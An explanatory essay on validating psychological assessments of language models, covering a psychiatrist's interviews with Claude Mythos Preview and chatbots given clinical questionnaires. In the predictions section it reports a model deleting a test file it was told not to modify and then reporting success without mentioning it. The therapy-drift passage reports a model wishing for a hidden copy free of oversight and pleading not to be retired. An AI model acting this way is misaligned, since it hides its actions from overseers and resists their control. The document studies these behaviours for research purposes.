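# Which professional disciplines can validly assess a language model's psychology

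## What a psychological assessment of a language model claims, and what makes it valid

A language model's psychology here means stable patterns in what it says and does, together with the internal states that cause them. A psychological assessment is an attempt to describe those patterns, and sometimes their causes, in words usually reserved for minds, such as "anxious", "agreeable", "deceptive" or "calm". Psychiatrists have interviewed models, and psychometricians, who specialise in measuring mental attributes, have given them personality questionnaires. Animal behaviour researchers have observed models and counted what they did, and interpretability researchers have examined their internal workings. Most of these researchers used methods they had developed for humans or animals, and these methods may not work on language models.

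### From text prediction to an assistant

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers used to predict what comes next in a text. In pre-training, its developers run it through a vast body of books, web pages, code and conversations, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to improve the predictions. Predicting text well requires more than grammar. For example, *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a short story in which Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, a network has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows.

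After pre-training, a network continues whatever text it is given. Developers turn it into an assistant by formatting its input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant and having it write the assistant's part. They then train it further on such dialogues, reinforcing helpful, accurate responses and discouraging wrong or harmful ones, a stage called post-training. The resulting character, which the model presents unless instructed to play another, is called the Assistant persona. Marks and colleagues, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, think that post-training mainly selects and refines a character the network had already learned to write. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this framing as now central to alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend.

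A language model takes into account only the text in its context window, normally the current conversation. By default, nothing carries over to the next conversation, so a psychologist who returns after a week will find that the model has no memory of the first session.

People describe models in psychological words partly because models produce so many of those words. Marks and colleagues note that Anthropic's Claude models express distress at repeated requests for harmful material and joy at fixing a difficult bug, although they know of nothing in the training that would directly reward this. Psychological words are also practical. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, point out that billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers) make it very hard to analyse a model part by part, so researchers look for other ways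 to understand what it does. A word such as "sycophantic", if it fits, summarises thousands of responses and helps researchers predict the next one.

### What an assessor may be claiming

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across a stated range of situations. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, gave the general form for people: someone who has the attribute will, "in situation X, act in manner Y (with a stated probability)". A claim about a model must likewise specify the situation, the behavior and the probability before anyone can check it. For example, "This model is a pushover" becomes checkable when restated as "When a user disputes a correct answer without giving a reason, this model withdraws the answer in at least a third of conversations".

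Assessors use the same vocabulary for claims of quite different strength. Marks and colleagues recount that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes wrote panicked text while playing Pokémon, and that its reasoning and decisions seemed to get worse when it did. This claim is only about a pattern of behaviour, and anyone with enough transcripts can test it.

The claim that an internal state caused the pattern is stronger, and it needs evidence from the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A recurring configuration of activations may have produced both the panicked words and the bad moves. Or the panicked words, once they were in the context window, may have led the network to continue the story of a panicking player. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher has to find the candidate state, change it, and see what happens to the behaviour. Researchers have done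 this for other traits. In a 2024 experiment cited by Marks and colleagues, Templeton and others found internal features that are active on text in which people are sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic, and could make the Assistant behave accordingly by injecting those features into the activations.

Saying that Gemini felt panic makes a further claim, this time about consciousness, which does not follow from the pattern of behaviour or its cause. An assessment of behaviour and its internal causes can be sound or unsound whether or not the model is conscious.

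### Reliability and validity

A construct is the unobserved attribute that a tester wants to measure, such as neuroticism or honesty. Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the construct. A bathroom scale that always reads 5 kg too high is very reliable but inaccurate, and repeating the measurement won't reveal the error.

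Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, separates three checks on reliability: whether the same test gives similar scores on another occasion, whether differently worded but equivalent versions agree, and whether the items for one construct hang together. Low reliability also limits what a study of validity can find. When a test and an outcome both contain random error, the correlation that a researcher observes between them is

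observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test × reliability of outcome).

A test with a reliability of 0.40 cannot correlate above √0.40, or about 0.63, even with an outcome measured without error. The Big Five Inventory-2 is a questionnaire for the five broad traits that psychologists found in human questionnaire data (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Its reliability in people is 0.76 to 0.84 over eight weeks, so its maximum correlation with an outcome is roughly 0.87 to 0.92. Lin judges that many measurements on language models fall well below such levels of reliability under realistic conditions.

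Criterion validity is the degree to which a test score predicts relevant behaviour outside the test. An employer who picks workers with a block-moving test can check this by seeing how well they work, and may care about nothing else. Validity is harder to establish for anxiety or rigidity, because no single outcome can serve as the standard. Cronbach and Meehl wrote "Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" for such cases.

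Cronbach and Meehl imagined a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation directly shows how well the test predicts sweating, but it is weak evidence that the test measures proneness to anxiety, because the test might instead measure academic ambition. Suppose the test also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with loss of intellectual efficiency under painful electric shocks and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. Ambition would then seem a poor explanation. Cronbach and Meehl argued that the case for a test grows as its results fit more of a "nomological network", the system of laws that ties a construct to other constructs and to observable behaviour.

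Validity is a matter of degree. In another of their examples, a supposed test of creativity correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which by definition has nothing to do with creativity, and 0.60 with a laboratory puzzle that requires some creativity. Squaring the correlations gives shares of variance. At least 16 per cent of what the test reliably measures is irrelevant, and at least 36 per cent is, tentatively, creativity, so the true share is between 36 and 84 per cent. They also warned against relying too heavily on the measure used to validate a test. In one example, a psychiatrist rates a patient as rigid partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter, which is not obviously a better sign of rigidity than the test that the rating would validate.

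In 1995 Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test. On the faulty scale, a reading of 70 doesn't support the interpretation "she weighs 70 kg", but two readings can support "she has lost 3 kg since March". Messick added that a score depends on who responds and in what setting, so whether its meaning holds in another population is always a question for research. The American testing profession adopted this view. Its *Standards*, as quoted in *Living in a Post Validity World* (2021), define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. Lin applies this to AI, arguing that a questionnaire with good evidence behind it in people does not stay valid merely because a model can fill it in plausibly.

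Messick used "score" to mean any summary of consistent behaviour, including clinical appraisals and records of observation. A psychiatrist's written impression of a model therefore needs the same sort of backing as a questionnaire result, even if it contains no numbers.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes a much simpler definition. A test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. Correlation may be evidence of validity, but it doesn't make a test valid. Readings on a bathroom scale correlate with height because tall people tend to weigh more, but the scale doesn't measure height. A scale that reads 5 kg too high is still a valid instrument for weight under this definition, although it is badly adjusted. *Rethinking psychological measurement*, a later paper by Higgins, Kaplan and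 colleagues, builds on the causal definition and argues that it makes the requirements for valid measurement clearer.

This disagreement has practical consequences for language models. A network trained on enormous amounts of human writing about worry may reproduce the human pattern of answers (people who worry also sleep badly and dread phone calls) even if nothing inside it corresponds to anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl would count a good match with the expected pattern as evidence that the test measures anxiety in the model. For Borsboom and colleagues, the match does not settle the question until someone shows what in the model causes the score to vary. Peereboom and colleagues accept this requirement but concede that nobody can prove that an unobservable trait exists and causes the answers; making that plausible requires a substantial theory, and none exists yet for machines. However, researchers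 with access to a network can inspect and alter its activations far more freely than anyone can alter a human brain, so the requirement, which human psychology seldom meets, may be easier to test in language models.

Comparing a model's score with human norms also requires measurement invariance, which means that the test must measure the same construct in the same way in both populations. Translation can break this. "I often feel blue" measures low mood in English, but its literal German translation is close to a colloquial expression for being drunk, so a researcher who compared English and German totals would be comparing sadness with drinking. Models' scores also vary with translation. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites deviations of 5 to 20 per cent between models' scores on translated versions of the same item. Even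 when all the respondents are human, cross-cultural researchers disagree about how strict to be. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, reports that some consider full invariance too much to ask for, while Meuleman and others reply that violations of it distort the conclusions.

### The four disciplines

Psychiatry studies mental disorder in people and how to treat it. Its main instrument is the interview. Cronbach and Meehl remarked that in an interview the psychiatrist observes the patient's voice, posture and expression as well as what the patient says. A text conversation with a model provides only the words. Psychiatrists also assume that the answers come from one continuing person who has a past to report and can suffer.

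Psychometrics studies how to measure attributes that can't be observed directly, and it relies on answers from many respondents to many items. Psychometricians assume that the respondents are separate individuals and that differences in the attribute cause differences in the answers. Peereboom and colleagues doubt that the first assumption holds for language models, because a model might equally represent the whole population whose writing it learned from, and because researchers can't validate a questionnaire on a single individual.

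Ethology is the study of animal behaviour, preferably in the animal's normal habitat. Ethologists observe and count behaviours using an ethogram, a defined catalogue of a species' behaviours, and don't use self-reports. They assume that observers can divide behaviour into recurring units and agree on which unit they have seen. In *Machine Psychology*, Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) suggest that tests in plain language can supplement or replace the simpler ethological methods, because a model can answer in words.

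Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a neural network. They record activations and look for directions associated with a concept. An emotion vector, for example, is a direction associated with an emotion concept such as "desperate". In steering, they add a vector to the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. They assume that they have named each direction correctly, and often that what they learn from a simplified case holds for the whole model.

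### Five questions for every case

Whatever validity finally consists in, an assessor from any of these disciplines has to answer the same questions.

1. Does the result repeat? Running the identical prompt again proves little. A setting known as temperature governs how much chance enters into a model's choice of words, and at zero the model always takes the likeliest one, so its answers hardly vary. Changes that ought not to matter make a better trial. Lin recounts an experiment by Oh and Demberg (2025) in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" in a moral dilemma as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. Developers also update their models, and evidence of reliability expires with the old version.

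2. What else could have produced it? A test can pick up something foreign to the construct. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) gives the example of a sycophancy test that merely measures politeness. Response bias, a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale whatever the item says, is another candidate, and designers of questionnaires include reverse-keyed items to catch it: on these, agreement indicates less of the trait, so a respondent who agrees both to being talkative and to being quiet has given the game away. Messick worried about pupils who already knew the passage in a reading test. Models may have met the whole test, since Big Five items appear word for word in text from the web. Hagendorff and colleagues recommend the experimenter's remedy, a control condition designed to rule out the rival explanation.

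3. Does it predict behaviour outside the test? Self-report, what a respondent says about itself, is cheap to collect and needs this check most. A model that describes itself as careful and organised should, if the score means conscientiousness, also finish its tasks and keep to deadlines. One failed prediction may be the fault of the outside measure, and a crude outside measure can still be a start. Cronbach and Meehl recalled that thermometers first won trust by agreeing roughly with the sense of touch, which they have long since overruled.

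4. Does the construct apply to a model at all? A model may agree with "I worry about the future". Anxiety in people, Lin argues, presupposes experience of time, a persistent self and a body that threats can harm, and nobody has established these for current models. Lin's way forward is the computational analog, a construct that keeps the theoretical role of the human one and drops the assumption of a human mechanism. For anxiety this might be an internal state that arises when a task goes badly and makes the model's decisions worse. Whether such a state deserves the old name is then partly a matter of convention, but whether it exists is not.

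5. Is the finding about the network, the Assistant persona or one conversation? One network can produce very different characters. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), the Google model Gemma 2 27B, told to act as a judge, introduced itself as "Judge LawBot", an AI. When the researchers steered its activations away from the Assistant, it wrote "I am the gavel, the scale of justice held aloft". Hagendorff and colleagues advise treating a self-report as a property of a model together with a particular prompt. Philosophers have found still more candidates for the thing that has the traits. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) weighs a persona within a single conversation against the same persona across all of a model's conversations, and *This Is So Claude!* (2026) cites a scheme with six options, among them the weights, the lineage of successive models, and the model together with the software around it.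 An assessor need not settle the philosophy, but does have to say how far the forecast reaches. Results from one conversation give little ground for predicting the next, and results about the Assistant may fail as soon as a user asks the model to play someone else.

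## A psychiatrist's 20 hours with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on a model's abilities, risks and conduct, with each major model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, has three pages on an outside psychiatrist who interviewed the model for about 20 hours and then built a test of its psychological defences. Because Mythos Preview is skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, Anthropic offered it only to selected partners, so most other clinicians have been unable to repeat the interviews.

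Anthropic studied the model's psychology for two reasons. First, Anthropic is deeply uncertain whether its models have experiences or interests that matter morally, and thinks it should collect what evidence it can. Second, it expects a model's psychology to affect its conduct, since a model in distress might act against the wishes of its users or developer. Because Claude has many human-like tendencies, Anthropic thought that methods for assessing people might help it understand Claude. The psychiatrist used clinical concepts to interpret the sessions, but Anthropic does not take their use as evidence that Claude has the same underlying processes as people.

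### The interviews

Psychodynamic psychiatry explores how unconscious patterns and emotional conflicts shape behaviour. The clinician encourages the patient to drop social convention and say whatever comes to mind, however rude or nonsensical, and looks for patterns in what the patient says.

The psychiatrist worked with an early snapshot of Mythos Preview, a version that Anthropic saved during training, in three or four half-hour sessions a week. The sessions formed blocks of 4 to 6 hours, each in a single context window. Twenty hours is about 40 sessions, or three to five blocks, so the psychiatrist began in a new context window three to five times. Forty sessions at that pace would take at least ten weeks, but Anthropic first opened an early version to its own staff only six weeks before it published the card. Either the psychiatrist began with an even earlier version or the description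 of the schedule is imprecise.

The diagnosis uses terms that the psychoanalyst Otto Kernberg made standard. Kernberg sorted personalities into neurotic, borderline and psychotic organisations, mainly by how stable a person's sense of self is, which defences they rely on, and how well they test reality. Reality testing is the ability to tell one's own thoughts and wishes from what is happening outside. A man who hears his colleagues plotting against him when no one is there lacks this ability. Identity diffusion is the lack of a coherent picture of oneself. Someone with a severe case may describe herself as devoted one week and worthless the next without noticing the contradiction. Neurotic organisation is the healthiest of Kernberg's levels and is not an illness. People at this level have a firm identity and test reality well, and their inner conflicts mainly cause worry, guilt or inhibition.

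The psychiatrist placed Mythos Preview at this level and found excellent reality testing and high impulse control. The neurotic traits were exaggerated worry, self-monitoring and compulsive compliance. Only mild identity diffusion suggested a borderline organisation, and there was no sign of psychosis. The main emotional states were curiosity and anxiety, followed by grief, relief, embarrassment, optimism and exhaustion. The core concerns were aloneness and discontinuity, uncertainty about identity, and a compulsion to perform and earn its worth. The psychiatrist also described a conflict between wanting to connect with the user and fearing dependence on them.

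A defence is a habitual, usually unconscious way of avoiding a painful feeling. Suppose a manager humiliates an employee in a meeting. The employee might lecture his friends on the sociology of hierarchies (intellectualization), decide that the manager was only trying to toughen him up (rationalization), or become effusively fond of her (reaction formation). He might shout at his children instead (displacement), accuse her of the hatred he feels himself (projection), or insist that nothing happened (denial). He might decide that the manager he admired yesterday is wholly evil (splitting), or imagine her dead and then bring her flowers (undoing).

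In the interviews, Mythos Preview relied mainly on intellectualization and compliance, which the psychiatrist considered a mature and healthy style. Not every ranking of defences supports this judgment. An appendix to DSM-IV, the American diagnostic manual of 1994, put intellectualization on the second-highest of seven levels, together with undoing and displacement, which Anthropic counts as immature.

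### The 475-prompt test

The psychiatrist then wrote a test to compare several Claude models. Each item is one prompt and one reply. Of the 475 prompts, 400 are emotionally charged and are meant to provoke one of the eight defences above. The other 75 are controls, either factual questions or emotional prompts that involve no conflict. Another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the replies using a clinical coding rubric.

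Anthropic reports the results as rounded percentages without counts, and does not make clear whether they are percentages of the 400 charged prompts or of all 475. The table gives approximate counts for both cases, with 95 per cent Wilson confidence intervals.

| Model | Replies with a defence | If out of 400 | If out of 475 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 15% | 60 (11.8–18.8%) | 71 (12.0–18.4%) |
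| Claude Opus 4.1 | 11% | 44 (8.3–14.4%) | 52 (8.4–14.1%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4% | 16 (2.5–6.4%) | 19 (2.6–6.2%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 16 (2.5–6.4%) | 19 (2.6–6.2%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2% | 8 (1.0–3.9%) | 10 (1.1–3.8%) |

The choice of denominator hardly matters. The difference between Opus 4 and Mythos Preview is far too large to be chance, but the difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview could be. If those last two models had the same underlying rate, a gap of 8 against 16 would still appear about one time in ten, and the real counts may be closer than that because of rounding. The intervals are also calculated as if the prompts were a random sample of emotional prompts in general, but one person wrote them, so the real uncertainty is larger.

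Eight or ten positive replies are too few to support conclusions about particular defences. If the psychiatrist divided the 400 prompts evenly, each defence had 50 prompts, and a model that showed no denial in 50 replies could still have a true denial rate of about 6 per cent.

The controls should show how often the judge finds a defence where there is none, but Anthropic does not report their results. Even if the judge found no defences in the 75 controls, its false alarm rate could still be almost 4 per cent, about twice the 2 per cent rate for Mythos Preview. Some or all of that 2 per cent may therefore be false alarms. It is just as possible that the judge misses defences. If it missed half of them, a true rate of 4 per cent would appear as 2 per cent.

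Another difficulty is that a Claude model scored the Claude models. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on a later model, objects that Anthropic's automated evaluators come largely from the same model family, so agreement among them may only reflect shared assumptions. The objection has some force here because the rates drop most between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 was the first model for which a large part of training used Anthropic's constitution, a document describing the character it wants Claude to have. Sonnet 4.6 came later. The newer models may be less defensive, or they may handle emotion in a way that is closer to what the judge treats as normal. Having human clinicians score a few hundred replies, without knowing which model wrote them, would help considerably in deciding between these explanations.

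### Whether the two methods agree

In the interviews, the model's main defensive style was intellectualization and compliance. The test found defences of any kind in only one reply in fifty, but intellectualization was the most common, so the two methods give it the same rank. They can't be compared on compliance, which is not among the eight defences that the test's prompts target.

Several things could explain the gap in frequency. The psychiatrist designed the test to detect maladaptive defences, so the rubric may not have counted intellectualization that the interviewer noticed and thought harmless. Defences might also need more time to develop than a single prompt allows. The topic may matter most, because Mythos Preview hedges at great length in conversations about itself. In automated interviews about its circumstances, it expressed high uncertainty about its own moral status every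 time, and Anthropic describes some of this hedging as overly performative. A clinician who spends 20 hours on such matters will hear a lot of abstract reasoning where a person would talk about feelings. That is good evidence of intellectualization in a human patient, but in Claude it may be a habit of speech from post-training that appears when the subject is Claude.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by applying the rubric to each turn of the existing interview transcripts and comparing passages about Claude's nature with all other passages. If the rate is high only in passages about Claude's nature, the interviews and the test sampled different topics. If the rate is low throughout, the psychiatrist and the judge mean different things by the word.

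### Would a second clinician reach the same diagnosis?

Anthropic reports on one psychiatrist and no second rater. Statisticians usually express agreement between two raters as Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two psychiatrists each call 80 per cent of their patients neurotic and 20 per cent borderline. If they assigned the labels at random, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 per cent, of patients. If they actually agree on 80 per cent, kappa is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38, which is mediocre.

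How well clinicians agree about human patients depends heavily on the method. In the field trials for DSM-5, the current American diagnostic manual, two clinicians separately interviewed each patient. Their agreement, measured by kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.54 for borderline personality disorder and only 0.28 for major depression. Both diagnoses have written criteria. Clinicians tend to agree less on psychodynamic formulations based on free conversation, so researchers developed structured interviews for personality organisation, with set questions and scoring rules. Trained raters agree much better when they use these interviews. Anthropic mentions no such instrument in its account of the 20 hours.

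A second opinion is unusually easy to get on a model. Another psychiatrist could rate the same transcripts without knowing the first one's conclusions, or start again with the same snapshot in a new context window, which is impossible with a person. Anthropic repeated its automated interviews in this way, with Claude Opus 4.6 questioning Mythos Preview about 50 times on each of 17 aspects of its situation. An AI judge rated Mythos Preview's positions as highly consistent. The outside group Eleos AI Research held another 259 interviews by hand. The model's stated opinions seem to be repeatable, but these interviews were not designed to test whether a diagnosis of neurotic organisation is repeatable too.

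The AI judge in the 475-prompt test needs a similar check, but simple percentage agreement would be useless for this. If a human rater found defences in 2 per cent of replies, a judge that never reported any would agree with the human 98 per cent of the time, yet its kappa would be zero.

### Other explanations for what the psychiatrist saw

The psychiatrist observed that the model responded coherently to ordinary therapeutic interventions. But its training text probably included many case histories and even more fictional therapists, so it would likely answer a therapist's questions as a recognisable patient would. Anthropic worries more generally that models' self-reports may reproduce memorised phrases, express emotions that training rewarded, or follow the framing of the prompt.

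The psychiatrist found that Claude was hyper-attuned to the therapist's every word. This may be accurate, but such attentiveness undermines the interview as a way to assess the model, because a respondent like this is likely to give interviewers what they are listening for. In the automated interviews, leading questions swayed Mythos Preview somewhat, but less than they swayed most earlier Claude models, which is some reassurance.

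Another finding is that Claude regulated its emotions better as the sessions progressed. Within a block, the therapy might have caused this, or it might have come from hours of calm conversation accumulating in the context window. Only the psychiatrist remembered anything from one block to the next, so any improvement across blocks would have to come from a change in how the psychiatrist conducted or perceived the sessions.

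The interviews had no comparison group. To provide one, the same psychiatrist could interview Opus 4 and a model from another company without being told which was which. If the psychiatrist found all three anxious about their worth and unsure of their identity, the explanation would be something common to AI assistants or the psychiatrist's way of interviewing them, rather than anything particular to Mythos Preview.

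Some of the concepts also change their meaning when a clinician applies them to a model. A person's complaint that nothing of her survives from one conversation to the next is a symptom, but the same sentence from a language model is a fairly accurate description of its context window. Similarly, uncertainty about identity counts towards identity diffusion in a person, who normally has a settled answer available, but philosophers still disagree about what "Claude" refers to. Two of the core concerns and the one borderline feature may therefore be largely correct beliefs about an unusual situation. The compulsion to earn its worth is harder to explain this way and is more interesting as a possible disposition.

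In people, reality testing means comparing thoughts with what they perceive, but the psychiatrist could check only whether Claude's words made sense within a conversation. Making sense in conversation is weak evidence that the model keeps track of what it has done when it works with files and tools.

It is also unclear how far the diagnosis extends. Anthropic's welfare research focuses on the Assistant persona, but the AI ethicist Joanna Bryson objects to treating even that as a single subject. In *Anthropic's AI Psychosis Is Covering Up a Gambling Problem* (2026), she writes that Claude "is not really one thing; it's a brand", covering many personas on several underlying models. She is criticizing Anthropic's view that its models may deserve moral consideration, which she sees as a way of avoiding responsibility for its products, but her point applies to any diagnosis of "Claude".

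Therapy itself may also change the persona that the psychiatrist is assessing. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes three simulated therapy sessions in which an AI investigator played the therapist and Mythos 5 drifted away from its usual persona. In one, it complained that Anthropic was ungrateful and asked to be thanked. In another, it expressed a wish for a hidden copy of itself that would run without Anthropic's oversight, and in the third it pleaded not to be retired. When the researchers added their standard welfare questions to these conversations, the answers were more negative than in ordinary interviews. The researchers chose the three transcripts to illustrate drift, which was rare overall, and Mythos 5 is a later model than Mythos Preview. Still, when a therapy conversation fills a context window for 4 to 6 hours, assessors should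 check for drift before generalising to the assistant that users meet.

### Five predictions and how they could fail

Anthropic calls the psychiatrist's assessments exploratory and warns that their implications for real-world behaviour are hard to predict. The limitations it lists are the restricted length of each context window, Claude's lack of memory between windows, and its lack of a biography in the usual sense. Anthropic still sets out five expectations about how Claude will behave in use, but it doesn't specify a situation, a frequency or a comparison model for any of them, so each needs to be more specific before it can be tested.

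One prediction from the assessment is that Claude is likely to evaluate its own behaviour and reasoning accurately even when it faces internal conflict. Testers could set coding tasks with two conflicting instructions and compare the model's final reports with the logs. The prediction fails if those reports omit or misdescribe what the model did clearly more often than reports on ordinary tasks. Anthropic's records from training include one such case. Mythos Preview had instructions not to modify a test file. It deleted the file, reasoning that "removing a file is different", and later reported success without mentioning the deletion. A psychiatrist could reasonably call this rationalization, but a test made of single emotional prompts could not detect it. One case does not refute a claim about what is likely, but it shows what kind of task to test.

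Anthropic also suggests that Claude's neurotic organisation may make it mildly rigid, so that it does not adapt itself to every user. A tester could check this by having a deferential user, an angry user and an expert each dispute the same correct answer. If Claude's position shifts with the user as much as other assistants' positions do, the prediction is wrong. As it stands, almost no evidence could count against the prediction, because the same assessment also describes compulsive compliance and extreme attunement to the therapist, so either firmness or flexibility would fit it.

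The third expectation is that Claude can handle stressful and emotionally charged situations with minimal distortion of reality or excessive intellectualization. Matched pairs of long conversations, one charged and one neutral, would test this. The expectation fails if factual errors or evasive abstractions are markedly more frequent in the charged conversations. The low score on the 475 prompts supports it, but only for single replies. Anthropic found that repeated failure at a task was the only consistent cause of negative emotion in actual use, so testers should include that kind of stress too. In one such episode, researchers gave the model an inequality that cannot be proved. The model reduced the problem to a trivial case, went over that approach 56 times, and finally presented an incorrect proof with confidence.

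The most striking prediction is that Claude will function at a high level despite distress caused by fear of failure and a compulsive need to be useful, and will probably suppress that distress to perform well. If calm replies count as suppression and upset replies count as distress, no reply can refute this. Testing it requires a measure of the model's internal state that doesn't depend on its words, such as the emotion vectors that interpretability researchers use. The prediction is wrong if that measure doesn't rise when the model keeps failing, or if it rises and the replies show the distress just as plainly, since the model is then not suppressing it.

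The evidence in the card favours the second of these outcomes. A broken tool returned no output over 847 attempts, and as internal signs of desperation built up, the model wrote code comments such as "This is getting desperate". Anthropic observed that such states frequently appear both internally and in the text. This supports the prediction's claim about failure but counts against its claim about suppression. A defender of the prediction could answer that users seldom read code comments and that only the final replies matter.

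The findings for Mythos 5 are mixed. Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into short descriptions. In one conversation with a furious user, the descriptions included words such as "abusive" while the model's written reasoning stayed sympathetic. The researchers caution that the descriptions can include made-up content. They also examined interviews in which the model's rating of its own situation differed most from its internal emotion measurements, and found no clear case of suppression.

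The last prediction is that Claude will be morally aware, conscientious and able to criticise itself. An observer could plant the model's own errors in its tasks and count how often it reports them unprompted. A low rate, or one no better than that of a model with a worse psychiatric profile, would refute the claim. The comparison is essential because developers train practically every commercial assistant to talk this way, so the description would fit most of them. The psychiatrist noted no unethical behaviour in 20 hours of conversation, but Anthropic's staff, who gave the model software tools and difficult goals, saw it act recklessly on rare occasions.

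### Criticism, and the cards that followed

Critics have mostly questioned whether a company can learn much from the self-descriptions of a model it trained. In *Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the next Claude model "learned to give approved answers on self-reports". Another essay, *Fable and Mythos Model Welfare*, credits Mythos Preview with being the first model to tell Anthropic's welfare team that such assessments could not be trusted. In 83 per cent of Anthropic's automated interviews, the model raised the concern that training had made its self-reports unreliable. When asked why, it usually pointed to Anthropic's interest in the answers. Anthropic suspects that this scepticism also comes from training, because the text its models learn from increasingly discusses the problem.

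The psychiatrist's interviews are a partial exception to Mowshowitz's account, because a model that had only learned to seem content should not have shown grief, exhaustion and a compulsion to earn its worth. In the automated interviews, barely 2 per cent of the model's ratings of its own situation went beyond mildly positive or mildly negative. A skilled clinician with 20 hours may be able to get past the approved answers, or a therapist's questions may lead the model to express distress just as a welfare researcher's questionnaire leads it to express equanimity. To test these explanations, the same psychiatrist could spend equal time with the same snapshot in a role unrelated to therapy, such as co-author or client, and other clinicians could rate both sets of transcripts with the psychiatrist's questions removed.

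Four later Anthropic system cards include no psychiatrist's assessment: the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 in May, the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 in July, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. Their welfare chapters rely on automated interviews, longer interviews by researchers, preference tests, and observations from training and use. The newer models look much like Mythos Preview in these assessments. On a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, Mythos 5 rated its circumstances at 4.51 on average and Mythos Preview at 4.43. None of these chapters discusses the neurotic organisation, the defences or the suppressed distress.

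## Clinical questionnaires and therapy sessions given to chatbots

Four months before Anthropic described its psychiatrist's interviews with Claude Mythos Preview, researchers at the University of Luxembourg published a similar exercise, but with scores. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) treated ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as psychotherapy clients, then gave them more than twenty questionnaires, most of them designed to screen people for conditions such as anxiety, depression and autism. They call the procedure PsAIch.

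### Scores at the edge of the human range

The researchers played a warm, encouraging therapist and asked open questions about early years, relationships, failures and fears, using a list written for human clients. Sessions with each model ran for up to four weeks. The model then filled in the questionnaires, still in the role of client. It received either one item per message or the whole questionnaire at once.

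The table shows some of the results for Grok 4 Expert, Gemini 3.0 Pro and the ChatGPT setting with the longest reasoning. In each pair, the first score comes from single items and the second from the whole questionnaire.

| Questionnaire (range) | Human cut-off | ChatGPT | Grok | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAD-7, anxiety (0–21) | 10 | 12 / 0 | 7 / 0 | 15 / 19 |
| Penn State, worry (16–80) | varies | 80 / 16 | 27 / 16 | 76 / 80 |
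| Edinburgh, postnatal depression (0–30) | 10 | 15 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 22 / 16 |
| OCI-R, obsessions and compulsions (0–72) | 21 | 24 / 0 | 19 / 0 | 65 / 53 |
| AQ, autism (0–50) | 32 | 31 / 13 | 25 / 24 | 38 / 33 |
| Trauma-related shame (0–72) | none | 3 / 1 | 47 / 1 | 72 / 66 |

If a patient had the scores in Gemini's column, a clinician would want to see them soon. ChatGPT's worry score falls from the maximum to the minimum when it receives all the items together instead of one at a time. Khadangi and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT and Grok often named a questionnaire when they saw all its items, and then gave the answers that indicated the fewest symptoms, as people do when they want to make a good impression. Format is only part of the explanation, because ChatGPT in its quick mode scored 0 for anxiety even when it received the items one at a time.

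The researchers report one score for each combination of model, setting and format, with no measure of spread. Their commentary conflicts with their table in places. They write that all three models reported worry that would be clearly pathological in a person, but Grok's score of 27 is near the bottom of the scale. They also write that ChatGPT's anxiety scores were rarely zero, but the table has zeros in four of its six settings.

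They say little about another result, from a questionnaire on mystical experience that psychologists have used with people who took the hallucinogen psilocybin. Grok and Gemini both scored 150 out of 150 when given the items one at a time. These scores are the same kind of evidence as the evidence for Gemini's shame, yet nobody proposes that the two chatbots have had the fullest mystical experience the questionnaire can record.

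### Training told as trauma

The therapy transcripts are more striking than the scores. Gemini compared its pre-training to waking up in "a room where a billion televisions are on at once". It described the people whose ratings shaped its later training as strict parents, and said safety testers had won its trust and then tricked it. It also said that the "100 Billion Dollar Error", a mistake about the James Webb telescope in a Google advertisement, had left it with a fear it called "Verificophobia". Grok described "hitting those invisible walls" and a lasting hesitation after its early training. ChatGPT's account was milder and focused more on its users.

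The researchers had not suggested any of this to Gemini, either by telling it that it was traumatised or by describing its training as abuse. However, Gemini could have produced the story without any memory of being trained, because a model can learn about such episodes from text. Newspapers covered the telescope mistake widely, and many web pages explain how companies train chatbots.

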